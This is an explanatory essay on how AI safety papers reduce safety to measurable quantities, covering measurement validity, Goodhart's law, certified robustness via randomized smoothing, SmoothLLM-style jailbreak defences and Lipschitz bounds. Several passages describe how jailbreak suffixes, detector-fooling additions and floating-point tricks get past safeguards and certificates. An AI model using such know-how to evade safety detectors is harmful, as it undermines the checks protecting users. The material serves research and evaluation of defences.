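# How technical papers turn AI safety into a single measurable quantity

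## How "safety" becomes a number, and what a number can support

AI safety is the field of research that tries to prevent or reduce harm from artificial intelligence systems. These harms range from a chatbot giving bad medical advice to a future system escaping human control, and nobody knows how to compute safety in that broad sense. Researchers in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data, therefore tend to pick a narrower quantity, show how to calculate or bound it, and present an improvement in it as progress on safety. A narrow measure is a computable quantity that stands in for the broad idea of safety.

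Four such measures recur in the literature. A robustness radius is the amount an input can change, such as through small shifts in an image's pixels, while a proof guarantees that the model's prediction stays the same. A spectral bound is a limit on how much a matrix inside a model can amplify the signals that pass through it. A calibration error is the gap between the probabilities a model states and how often it is right. A refusal rate is the share of a given set of harmful requests that a model declines.

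Even a correct value for any of these does not show how many people a system will hurt or how badly, which is roughly what engineers outside AI mean by safety.

### What engineers mean by safety

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who draft standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on how much people come into contact with a hazard, whether something goes wrong, and whether they can avoid harm when it does. The guide defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". A society's values at a given time determine what is tolerable, so the definition requires a judgement that no calculation can supply.

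The guide also advises against using "safe" as an adjective where it adds nothing, because people take it to mean there is no risk. For example, it recommends "protective helmet" over "safety helmet". A machine-learning paper that followed this advice would write "robust to small pixel changes" in many places where papers now write "safe".

Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, stress that whether a system is safe depends on where people use it and what they use it for, as well as on the system itself. They also trace how the word "safety" has expanded in discussions of AI to include new kinds of harm, such as systemic injustice and human extinction, and milder harms, such as those to mental wellbeing. As the word's meaning expands, any single number captures less of it.

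*Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) brought the engineering definition of safety into machine learning. It gives every outcome a cost and counts an unwanted outcome as a harm only if its cost passes some threshold. A wrong diagnosis may be a harm, while a video service's choice of the wrong compression level is only an error. The paper defines safety as reducing both risk and epistemic uncertainty. Risk is the expected cost of harm when the probabilities are known. Epistemic uncertainty means that the probabilities are wholly or partly unknown, for lack of knowledge that somebody could in principle gather.

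Standard training deals with only part of this. A learning algorithm looks for a function h, from inputs X to predictions, that makes the expected loss small:

R(h) = E[L(h(X), Y)]

Here Y is the right answer and L grows with the distance between prediction and answer, for instance (h(X) − Y)². Nobody has the true distribution of X and Y, so the algorithm minimizes the average loss over m training examples instead:

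(1/m) · Σ L(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Varshney gives several reasons why a system can score low on this average and still be dangerous. The examples may come from a different population than the cases the system will be used on. Even when they come from the right population, they may include none from its rare regions, where the model's behaviour then depends on assumptions built into the method. The mathematics linking the average to the true expectation works for large numbers, but a clinic may use the model on only a handful of patients. L also measures prediction error rather than loss of life. The same limitation applies to averages generally, including most of the scores that papers report as safety results.

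In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) define AI safety research as any project that aims to prevent or reduce harms, large or small, from the development and deployment of AI. They defend this definition against two narrower views, that the field is mainly about catastrophes from future systems and that only work using the methods of safety engineering qualifies. Work on robustness and calibration easily meets their definition, as an attempt to estimate and improve the reliability of a system's components. But because their criterion concerns aims, a paper can belong to AI safety even if the quantity it improves has no effect on harm.

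Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a very large or irreversible scale, such as mass death or the permanent loss of human control. This term also needs a threshold, and *California SB 53* (2025), a state law on developers of the most compute-intensive models, sets one. In AGORA's text of the law, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user. Some researchers use the term to mean human extinction, which is a far higher threshold, so an argument about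 one kind of risk does not establish the other.

### From a concept to a score

Social scientists have spent decades measuring things that nobody can observe directly, such as democracy or ideology. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, borrow measurement theory from the social sciences and separate four levels. The first is a broad concept, with all the meanings people attach to it. The second is an explicit definition, which keeps only some of those meanings. The third is a concrete procedure or formula that stands for the concept, and the fourth is the score it produces. Choosing that procedure or formula is called operationalization.

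Their running example is text that demeans social groups. The broad concept covers every group and every way of demeaning it. The definition might name particular groups and particular patterns of language, such as comparing a group to an animal or a disease. As a procedure, the researchers could write guidelines and train annotators to count these patterns in each chatbot output, with the total as the score.

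People can object at each level, and it matters which. Leaving common slurs off the list of patterns is a fault in the definition, while a bug that drops one pattern from the total is a fault in the procedure. Wallach and colleagues complain that machine-learning researchers often jump from the broad concept straight to the procedure. Without a written definition, critics can't tell which kind of fault they have found, or whether the researchers would agree that it is one.

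Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the concept that its users take it to measure. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is separate from precision by using a deliberately terrible definition, under which a response is undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". A one-line program can apply this rule perfectly. Two laboratories would get identical results, and they could rank models and attach confidence intervals to the ranking. But a gardening assistant would be rated one of the most dangerous systems. Changing the procedure or collecting more data would not help, because the fault is in the definition.

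There is usually no true value to check a safety score against, but researchers can collect indirect evidence of how good the score is. They can check whether it agrees with other measures of the same concept, differs from measures of other concepts, and predicts anything outside the test. The early signs on agreement are poor. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 standard test sets, found that those with the same safety label often rank models differently, while tests of the same capability mostly agree.

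### From a score to a catastrophe

Suppose that a paper reports a better score and closes with a sentence about catastrophic risk. Between the two lie three inferences:

- from the score to a property of the model, for instance from declining 98% of the test requests to a general tendency to decline harmful requests;
- from that property to harm in use, meaning that fewer people get hurt, or get hurt less badly, because the model has it;
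- from harm in use to catastrophic risk, possibly from other and much stronger systems.

Construct validity concerns whether a score measures the property it is meant to measure. Drawing conclusions about harm from that property also requires facts about the world outside the model. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that plan and act, treats robustness as often necessary for safety but not sufficient. A model can be robust and still unsafe if it gives the same harmful answer however a user words the question.

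How often users make a request also matters. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes multiplying the share of test requests that a model fails to refuse by the frequency of such requests in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, failed to refuse 2.2% of requests about self-harm and 4.9% of requests for hateful or toxic content. Requests for hateful or toxic content were also nearly three times as common, so their estimated exposure was about 7 in 100,000 queries, compared with 1 in 100,000 for self-harm. An estimate of risk would still need the severity of each, and the multiplication assumes that the test requests resemble the ones people actually send.

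A safety score can also make a model look worse than it is. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) describes a test in which jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) "broke" Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in 40% of cases by the conventional count. When one annotator counted only responses that could help someone do real harm, the figure was 0%. Three other graders, working from a published rubric, got between 1.9% and 11.6%. All of these figures are far below 40%, but the corrected count has a validity problem too, because there is no agreed definition of actionable harm.

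Few researchers have tried to link test results to harm explicitly. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) did so for one kind of cybercrime, an attack on a large company, in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. They showed security experts a task from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and asked them to suppose it was the hardest one a language model could solve. The experts then estimated how likely a criminal group with that model was to produce working malware. They started from a baseline of 25% without any model. Their estimates rose to 30–35% for the models of early 2025 and to 40–65% for a model that could solve the whole test.

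Those ranges come from a very small group of experts who disagreed widely, and only seven of them answered every question. The malware step was one of six components in the attack scenario, and the experts were asked to assume that the group already had access to the model and had tricked its way into the company's systems. Estimating this one link took a lot of work, and the result has wide error bars and falls well short of an estimate of catastrophic risk.

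Researchers who draw conclusions about future catastrophe from present harms must assume that present and future systems are similar enough for lessons about one to apply to the other. Harding and Kirk-Giannini call this an auxiliary premise. It is sometimes plausible. They point out that language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in the training text, so work on one problem may well help with the other. The premise is much less certain in other cases, such as a method of oversight that works on systems that only write text. Experiments on present systems don't show whether the premise is true. Two teams could run much the same experiment, and only one of them might describe it as work on catastrophic risk. Murray and colleagues add that some of the feared events, including loss of control, have no precedent, so researchers have to rely mostly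 on expert judgement.

The main worry about narrow measures is that nobody argues for these later steps. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025, found that 93.8% relied on automated metrics, while only 0.8% drew on deployed systems and 0.4% audited one. Researchers can reasonably divide the work, so a mathematician who proves a bound needn't also run a field study. But someone has to run one, and at these rates few people in the same literature do.

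### The case for narrowing

Still, a technical field probably couldn't do without narrow measures. Nobody can prove that a classifier is safe, but it is possible to prove that no change to an input below a certain size will alter its prediction. Other researchers can compare this claim with rival claims and try to improve on it. They can also refute it with a single counterexample below the stated size, which they couldn't do with a claim as vague as "our system is responsible."

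Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, see an advantage for machine learning over older branches of engineering. The designer of a learning system, unlike the designer of a toy, has to write down a loss function. That function can explicitly include the harm an error does to people, and training then reduces that harm automatically. Wallach and colleagues see a partly political benefit in a written definition, because policymakers or members of an affected group can dispute what it includes without having to read the code.

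Widening the measure by combining several tests into a composite score isn't clearly an improvement either. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), which audits HarmBench, a single set of harmful requests, argues that validity is easier to examine in one component dataset than in a composite. A composite may be adequate for ranking models by overall safety, but decisions about safety often depend on one component, where an auditor can at least ask whether the test items measure a single thing. This argument favors keeping the measure narrow and limiting claims to what it covers, much as the standards bodies recommend for helmets.

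### Goodhart's law

A score that is valid when researchers introduce it can become invalid because people use it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once somebody relies on them for control. Marilyn Strathern gave the familiar wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) points out that deep learning makes a measure the target by definition, because training consists of optimizing one.

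*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four ways that optimizing a measure can fail to serve the goal behind it, taken from David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. In the regressional case, the measure tracks the goal imperfectly, so choosing the top scorers partly means choosing those whose scores are too high by luck. In the extremal case, optimization pushes a system into conditions where the old correlation no longer holds, often without warning. For example, a model that declines every request has a refusal rate of 100% but is of no use to anyone. In the causal case, somebody raises the score in a way that doesn't affect the goal, and in the adversarial case, somebody with other aims games the measure.

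Goodhart's law has exceptions, which mathematicians have begun to identify. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes how the effect of optimizing a measure depends on the discrepancy between the measure and the goal. If the goal has a heavier tail than the discrepancy, meaning it takes extreme values more often, a very high score is mostly due to real success, and raising the score continues to help. As the discrepancy's tail grows heavier, very high scores come to consist mostly of error, and further optimization achieves nothing. If that tail is heavier still, the goal gets worse as the score improves.

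Earlier results of this sort assumed that goal and discrepancy are independent, which is doubtful for something as complex as safety. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop this assumption. They find that dependence does not change the nature of the Goodhart effect when both goal and discrepancy have light tails. They also construct a case where only the discrepancy has a heavy tail, and over-optimization occurs at a rate that depends on how heavy that tail is.

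Hardly anyone knows what the tails of the distribution look like for a refusal rate or a calibration error. An outsider can sometimes find out whether the developer trained the model against the test. If so, the same score is weaker evidence.

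## Proofs about changed inputs: the robustness radius

However many inputs a test contains, an attacker can look for one that it left out. This is easy with image classifiers. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter explain in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that an attacker can usually alter a correctly labeled picture so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet the classifier now gives the wrong label. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. The attacker finds one by running much the same procedure that trained the model, but adjusting the picture instead of the model's weights.

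Researchers responded with training methods and filters that stopped the known attacks, but other researchers then broke many of these defences with stronger attacks. Cohen and colleagues point out that such a defence is known only to stop particular attacks.

A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that a model's output will not change under a stated set of input changes. For a classifier g, an input x and a radius r, it has this form:

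g(x + δ) = g(x) for every δ with ‖δ‖ < r

Here δ is the change and ‖δ‖ is its size, usually the Euclidean norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value. The same line contains the threat model, or what the attacker is allowed to do. The attacker may know everything about the model and search in any way, but ‖δ‖ must stay below r.

For a classifier that draws a straight boundary between two classes, the largest valid r is the distance from x to the boundary. Neural networks have far more complicated boundaries. In 2019, exact methods worked only for moderately sized networks. Methods that needed less computation, including those that use Lipschitz constants (covered in the next section), couldn't give useful guarantees for networks large enough for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

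### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gets around this by certifying a different classifier, the smoothed classifier g, which can be built from any base classifier f. To classify a picture x, g adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value and runs f on the result. It repeats this many times with fresh noise and returns the class that f predicts most often.

Let pA be the probability that f picks the top class on a noisy copy, and pB the probability for the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that g's prediction stays the same within the radius

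r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean of the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33.

The proof is easiest to follow with two classes, where pB = 1 − pA. When an attacker moves the picture by δ, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it. If δ is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the vote can't have changed much. How much could it change at worst? Among all base classifiers with the same pA, the one that loses the most votes turns out to have a straight boundary at right angles to δ. On the shifted cloud, it picks the original class with probability

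Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ)

where Φ is the reverse of Φ⁻¹. This stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ < σ · Φ⁻¹(pA), which is what the formula for r gives for two classes. Since no base classifier can do worse, the guarantee holds for every f, including a huge network that nobody understands. It is also the best possible guarantee from this information, because beyond r there is always some f with the same probabilities whose smoothed prediction flips.

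Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so the theorem has to be applied using a statistical estimate. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the top class and another 100,000 to find a lower limit for pA, accepting a chance of up to 0.1% that the resulting radius was too large. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet picture. Large radii require many copies. Even if f gives the same answer on every copy, certifying a radius of 4σ takes on the order of 100,000 copies.

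On ImageNet, the classifiers correctly classified and certified 49% of test pictures at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. Larger radii require more noise, which makes pictures harder to recognize. The classifiers used for these three radii correctly classified 67%, 57% and 44% of unaltered pictures, respectively.

### How far a radius of 1.16 reaches

Suppose that pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5, pA is 0.99 and pB is 0.01. Then r = 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326) ≈ 1.16. If an attacker makes a change of size 1.0, the top class still gets at least 63% of the vote. At size 1.16, the guaranteed share falls to half.

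A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the attacker changes all of them equally, each can move by only 1.16/√150,528 ≈ 0.003, about three-quarters of one grey level on the usual scale of 255. A person would not notice such a change, so ruling out every change of this size is an achievement.

But flipping a patch of 10 by 10 pixels from black to white changes 300 values by 1 each, so the norm of the change is √300 ≈ 17.3, about fifteen times the radius. The patch covers 0.2% of the picture and could pass for a small sticker, yet the certificate doesn't rule out that it changes the prediction. Rotating or shifting the picture can also produce a change with a large norm, even though anyone could still recognize the content.

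The choice of norm also matters. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, work out what a certificate in one norm guarantees against an attacker using another. If the attacker may change every value up to some limit, a Euclidean radius r in d dimensions rules out attacks only up to a limit of r/√d, which for this picture is the same 0.003. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, tests small pictures against changes of up to 8 grey levels per value. On the larger picture here, a change of 8 levels everywhere would have a Euclidean norm of about 12.

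### Certified and wrong

The main argument of Cullen and colleagues would apply even if the radii were much larger. A certificate bounds the distance to the nearest change of class. Papers often describe this as the distance to the nearest adversarial example, which is true only if the original prediction is correct.

Suppose an attacker has already altered a picture of a stop sign, and the model classifies it as a speed limit sign. If the model also gives that label to most of the noisy copies, the wrong label gets a certificate, which guarantees that small changes to the picture will not restore the correct one. A user therefore can't tell from a certificate whether the input is clean or the label is correct.

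They make the point with a classifier that ignores its input and returns the same class with probability 0.75 for every picture. With σ = 0.5, the formula certifies a radius of about 0.34 around every possible picture. The true radius is infinite because the prediction never changes, so the classifier is perfectly robust even though it is useless.

In testing, Cohen and colleagues count a picture only if the prediction is both certified and correct, so a classifier that gives every picture the same label would score about 0.1% on ImageNet. In use, nobody has the correct label, so a hospital or a car gets the radius without the correctness check that made the published figure meaningful.

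Cullen and colleagues add that certificates can help an attacker, who can use the radius to rule out places to search. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. In their view, a user can reliably act only on a prediction's failure to get a certificate. They also worry that the word "guarantee" will lead organizations to neglect other protections. They support this prediction about people's behaviour mainly by analogy with data privacy, where promises of protection have sometimes served as advertising.

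Another weakness is that the proofs assume exact arithmetic, while computers round numbers to a finite set of values called floating-point numbers. Rounding can make the computed radius slightly larger than the true one. *Getting A-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) uses this in an attack. The attack moves the input towards the nearest boundary by the computed radius, then tries many neighbouring floating-point values until one changes the prediction while its computed distance from the original input is still within the radius.

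The attack would never work if the certificates were sound, but it worked more than 50% of the time on random linear classifiers, up to 23% on a linear model for handwritten digits and up to 15% on a neural network. When Jin and colleagues also allowed for rounding in the size of the attacker's change, the rates fell but stayed above zero. Their solution is interval arithmetic, which keeps a lower and an upper limit for every quantity, rounding the lower one down and the upper one up. Subtracting a small safety margin from the radius isn't reliable, because the error grows with the number of features and operations. They still found successful attacks within some radii after reducing them by 0.1.

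Many of these attacks depend on differences around the thirteenth decimal place, so the sticker is a much bigger practical worry. Still, a radius that is even slightly too large has not been proven.

### What only a proof can give

Cullen and colleagues accept the mathematics. If a defender knows that attackers' changes can't exceed the certified size in the certified norm, no attacker can change the prediction, even with full access to the model or a method nobody has invented yet. A defender might know this if, for example, the system compared each incoming picture with a trusted original and rejected any that differed by more than r.

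Testing cannot replace such a proof, because an attack can only give an upper limit on robustness, and a lower limit requires a proof. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents a strong attack on language models and the safety detectors that screen requests to them. The attack reduced most defences without randomness to almost 0% robustness. Against randomized defences, the same attack with 20 added tokens (words or pieces of words) still left measured robustness above 60%. Their true robustness must be much lower, because 20 tokens are enough to change what a request appears to mean. For example, an attacker could append an instruction to refuse and explain the danger, and a detector might then classify the whole request as harmless. The randomness made this weakness harder for the attack to find but did not remove it.

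Cullen and colleagues also consider the objection that a partial improvement in security is still an improvement, and that certificates are for technical users who know their limits. They grant the first part but reply that non-technical people will also make decisions based on these claims. This seems right, but it is more an argument for better labels than against certificates. A buyer can compare "certified to a Euclidean radius of 1.16" with the attacks they expect, but can't do that with "certified robust".

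### SmoothLLM and its assumption

This idea needs some adjustment for language models. Free-form answers don't belong to classes, so something has to sort them before a vote is possible. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) adds a separate classifier to do this, and notes that the usual tens or hundreds of thousands of samples per input are impractical for large models. Prompts are also made of characters, which can't be changed slightly by adding Gaussian noise.

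*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) uses typing errors instead, to defend against adversarial suffixes. These are strings of near-gibberish that an automated search adds to a harmful request to make the model comply. These suffixes are fragile. On two open models, randomly changing about 10% of a suffix's characters could bring the attack's success rate below 1%.

SmoothLLM makes N copies of each incoming prompt, randomly changes q% of the characters in every copy, and sends them all to the model. A judge, which can be a person, rule or model, labels each response as harmful or not. If more than half are labeled harmful, the system returns one of those. Otherwise it returns one of the others.

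Let α be the probability that a single altered copy fails to jailbreak the model. The copies are independent, so the probability that the defence succeeds is

Σ C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to t = N

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With 10 copies, α = 0.8 gives a success probability of 99.4%, but α = 0.4 gives only 37%. More copies help only if α is above one half. With 100 copies and α = 0.4, the defence succeeds about 3% of the time.

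The guarantee therefore depends on α, and calculating α requires an assumption about the attack. Robey and colleagues assume that the suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that the jailbreak fails if k or more of the suffix's characters change and works otherwise. Then α is essentially the chance that at least k of the random changes land in the suffix, which can be calculated by counting. (The printed formula for α uses the number of changed characters in one place where it should use the suffix length, so it gives the wrong answer unless the two are equal.) They describe k-instability as a simplifying assumption. Nobody has proved it for any real suffix, and a defender who receives a prompt doesn't know its k.

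Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on the same two models, Llama 2 and Vicuna, each with 7 billion parameters. As they changed more characters, the attack's success rate declined along a smooth curve and didn't suddenly drop to zero. They replace the assumption with "(k, ε)-unstable", under which a jailbreak still works with probability at most ε after k or more changes. This gives a lower limit:

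α ≥ (1 − ε) · P(at least k changes land in the suffix)

In one of their examples, the prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, the defence changes 24 characters in total, and ε = 0.05. The formula gives α ≥ 0.82 for k = 8, but the lower bound drops to 0.39 for k = 11. Raising k, which somebody has to estimate, by three characters therefore cuts the guarantee from over 99% to about a third.

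They suggest that an organization first choose the ε it can tolerate and then read k off a curve fitted to measured attacks. For one attack on Llama 2, ε = 0.05 gives k = 6, and about 10 copies are enough for a success probability of 95%. Their fitted curves level off above zero, at 1.3% in this case and 4.3% in another, so no value of k would achieve an ε below that level.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra call the old assumption overly conservative, which is only half right. It does underestimate the defence by treating fewer than k changes as harmless to the attack, but it also treats k or more changes as always fatal to the attack, so the certificate overstates the protection. Their version fixes this, but it makes the certificate a prediction that future attacks will resemble the measured ones. They acknowledge that the curve may not hold for other models or attacks, and they assume an attacker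 who doesn't adapt to the defence.

### How newer certificates word their claims

A certificate can avoid any assumption about the suffix, but its radius becomes small. Chen and colleagues certify a safety detector built on GPT-4o to an average radius of 2.02 tokens, so the guarantee covers replacing about two tokens anywhere in the request. For a detector built on Llama 3, with changes confined to a suffix region, the average is 6.41. These certificates cover the detector's verdict, not what the language model would write, and they don't cover attacks that rewrite the whole request as a story or a role-play. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, observe that when an attack doesn't meet a certificate's conditions, the user is left with the undefended model's behavior.

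Some of the 2026 papers word their claims much more broadly than their theorems allow. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, scramble each copy of a prompt and then have it paraphrased back into normal text before the vote. Their theorem guarantees success with probability at least 1 − ε if

α ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) / 2N)

With 10 copies, the paper's bound requires α to be at least 0.89 for a 95% guarantee. The paper calls this bound tight, although the binomial formula already gives 95% at α = 0.7. The word "guaranteed" in the title therefore depends on the same unknown α as before. The paper also assumes that α rises at least in proportion to the amount of scrambling.

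Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, promise a "deterministic certificate of safety". Their method randomly hides all but k tokens of the user's request and takes a vote on whether the request is harmful. The certificate covers up to R altered tokens in the part of the prompt that the user controls. They estimate the vote by sampling and typically accept a 0.1% chance of error, so the certificate is not deterministic in the ordinary sense.

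There is a more serious problem with the condition they print for R:

pA − pB > 1 − 2 · P(no altered token among the k kept)

If a request has 20 tokens, the method keeps 10 of them in each sample, and an attacker alters one token, then half of all samples contain the altered token. With an original vote of 75% to 25%, the condition holds because 0.5 > 0, so the method certifies the request against this attacker. But all the votes for the losing side might have come from samples without the altered token, and that token could flip every sample that contains it. The vote would then be 25% to 75%, and the verdict would change. A sound condition needs 2 in place of the 1 on the right-hand side. The printed certificate therefore doesn't follow, though the reported drop in attack success, from 84.2% to 1.2% for one type of attack, could still hold because it is an experimental result.

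In *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) study whole conversations, where even good guarantees weaken quickly. If the certified probability of staying safe is 0.95 per turn, multiplying across turns gives 0.60 after 10 turns and 0.36 after 20. They get better bounds by assuming that a conversation usually keeps most of its safety margin from one turn to the next. If this happens with probability 0.98 per turn, the figure after 20 turns is 0.67.

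In a paragraph headed "Scope of certification", Liu and colleagues state that the formal guarantee covers only small edits to a reference message, such as a few changed characters. It does not cover attacks that work through meaning, such as leading a model step by step towards a harmful answer. They did run such attacks, and the models stayed safe more often than the bound required, but they present this as an experimental finding. They also estimate figures like the 0.98 by sampling, because their theoretical method often gives a bound of zero in practice.

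Other researchers put a bound on how often a model produces a bad output instead of proving a radius. *Lumos* (2025) draws prompts at random from a distribution, counts the acceptable responses, and computes a confidence interval for the true rate. The resulting certificate applies to the average over that distribution, so it may not hold for prompts an attacker chooses.

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) fix a single prompt and consider the tree of all possible responses, in which each branch adds a token with a known probability. They search for harmful branches and add up their probabilities. The only possible error is missing some, so the total is a proven lower limit on the probability of harm. It holds even when harm is so rare that ordinary sampling would find none.

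Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) note in *BEAVER* that a lower limit on harm can prove that a model is unsafe but never that it is safe. Their method keeps both an upper and a lower limit, and explores the most likely responses first. The gap between the limits is the total probability of the unexplored responses, since these could all be harmless or all be harmful. They applied the method to leaks of private data, insecure code and toxic text in five open models. For every task and model, they found with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the adversarial contexts in the set they sampled from were risky.

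All these results depend on a program that determines what counts as a violation, which may be as simple as a list of forbidden words. Wadhwa and colleagues say that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, so their guarantees hold only for the specification they chose.

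## Proofs about matrices: spectral bounds

Randomized smoothing treats a network as a black box and can need 100,000 runs to certify one picture. An older approach derives a guarantee from the network's weights. A neural network mostly multiplies vectors by matrices, so a limit on how much each matrix can amplify a vector gives a limit for the whole network. This limit takes little compute to calculate and holds for every input.

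### Norm, radius and Lipschitz constant

The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. For a diagonal matrix, it is the largest entry, ignoring signs. The matrix diag(2, 0.1) doubles a vector's first coordinate and shrinks the second to a tenth, so its spectral norm is 2.

The spectral radius of a matrix is the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. An eigenvalue is the factor by which the matrix scales a vector whose direction it doesn't change. When the matrix is applied repeatedly, every vector eventually shrinks toward zero if the spectral radius is below 1, and some vectors grow without limit if it is above 1.

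A matrix's spectral radius and spectral norm can be far apart. The matrix with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5) has a spectral radius of 0.5, because both of its eigenvalues are 0.5. But it turns the vector (0, 1) into (10, 0.5), so its spectral norm is just over 10. Applying it again gives (10, 0.25), then (7.5, 0.125), and after ten applications the first coordinate is down to about 0.2. A system with a small spectral radius can therefore amplify a disturbance tenfold before it fades.

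The Lipschitz constant extends the spectral norm to functions that aren't matrices. It is the smallest L for which

‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ L · ‖u − v‖ for all inputs u and v

*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) reviews how researchers compute and use these constants. When one function feeds into another, the constant of the combination is at most the product of their constants. A network alternates matrices with simple functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and has a constant of 1. The product of the matrices' spectral norms is therefore an upper bound on L for the whole network.

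Small errors in the factors of this product multiply. Luo and colleagues correct the constant of the sigmoid, another common function between layers, from 1 in earlier work to 1/4. In a network with ten sigmoid layers, this correction alone makes the bound about a million times smaller.

The product can also be a loose bound when every factor is exact. Suppose a network applies diag(2, 0.1) and then diag(0.1, 2). Each has a spectral norm of 2, so the bound is 4. Together they multiply both coordinates by 0.2, so the true constant is 0.2. The bound multiplies the norms as if both matrices stretched the same direction most, but here the second matrix shrinks the direction that the first stretches. If the network repeats this pair ten times, the bound is about a million and the true constant is about one ten-millionth.

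*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) points out that the exact Lipschitz constant of a large network is hard to compute. Most researchers therefore settle for upper bounds. A small upper bound proves that a network is insensitive, but a large one is almost uninformative, because the network may be sensitive or the bound may be loose.

### From a constant to a robustness radius

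A classifier gives each class a score and picks the highest. Let m be the gap between the top score and the runner-up. If an attacker changes the input by δ, the list of scores moves by at most L · ‖δ‖. In the worst case, the top score falls and the runner-up rises by the same amount, so the gap shrinks by at most √2 · L · ‖δ‖. The prediction therefore stays the same as long as

‖δ‖ < m / (√2 · L)

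With a gap of 3 and L = 10, the robustness radius is about 0.21. Computing it takes a single run of the network and no sampling, so there is no chance of sampling error.

A low Lipschitz constant L does not by itself show that a classifier is robust. Dividing all the classifier's scores by L changes its constant to 1 without changing its predictions. The radius also stays the same, because the gap is divided by the same factor. Readers therefore need both the Lipschitz constant and the gaps to calculate the radius.

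### A transformer with a bound of 10²⁶⁴

This method is hard to apply to transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Their attention mechanism, which lets each token draw on the others, has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. Newhouse and colleagues made a bound possible by scaling attention differently and removing layer normalization, which rescales the vectors inside the network.

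Newhouse and colleagues also changed how each block of the network combines its output with its input. Normally the network computes x + block(x), which can double the Lipschitz constant even if the block's constant is 1, so the bound could reach about 17 million after 24 such steps. They instead used a weighted average of the two terms, which keeps the constant at 1 if the block's constant is 1. After every training step, they pushed each matrix's norm (a rescaled spectral norm) back under a chosen cap.

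The models had 145 million parameters and learned to predict the next token of internet text. A strict cap gave a strong guarantee and a poor model:

| Cap on each matrix | Upper bound on L | Validation accuracy | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 0.7 billion |
| 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 0.7 billion |
| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 2.8 billion |
| None (standard baseline) | None | 39.4% | 0.7 billion |

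The guarantee that a bound of 10²⁶⁴ provides depends on how the paper measures size. The model represents each token as a vector. Newhouse and colleagues take the root mean square of the changes to each token's vector, then the largest value over all tokens. They measure changes in the output the same way. The root mean square over a long list can be small even when one entry changes a lot, so bounding the change in the gap between two scores requires a further factor of √(2V), where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. For a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, this factor is about 316.

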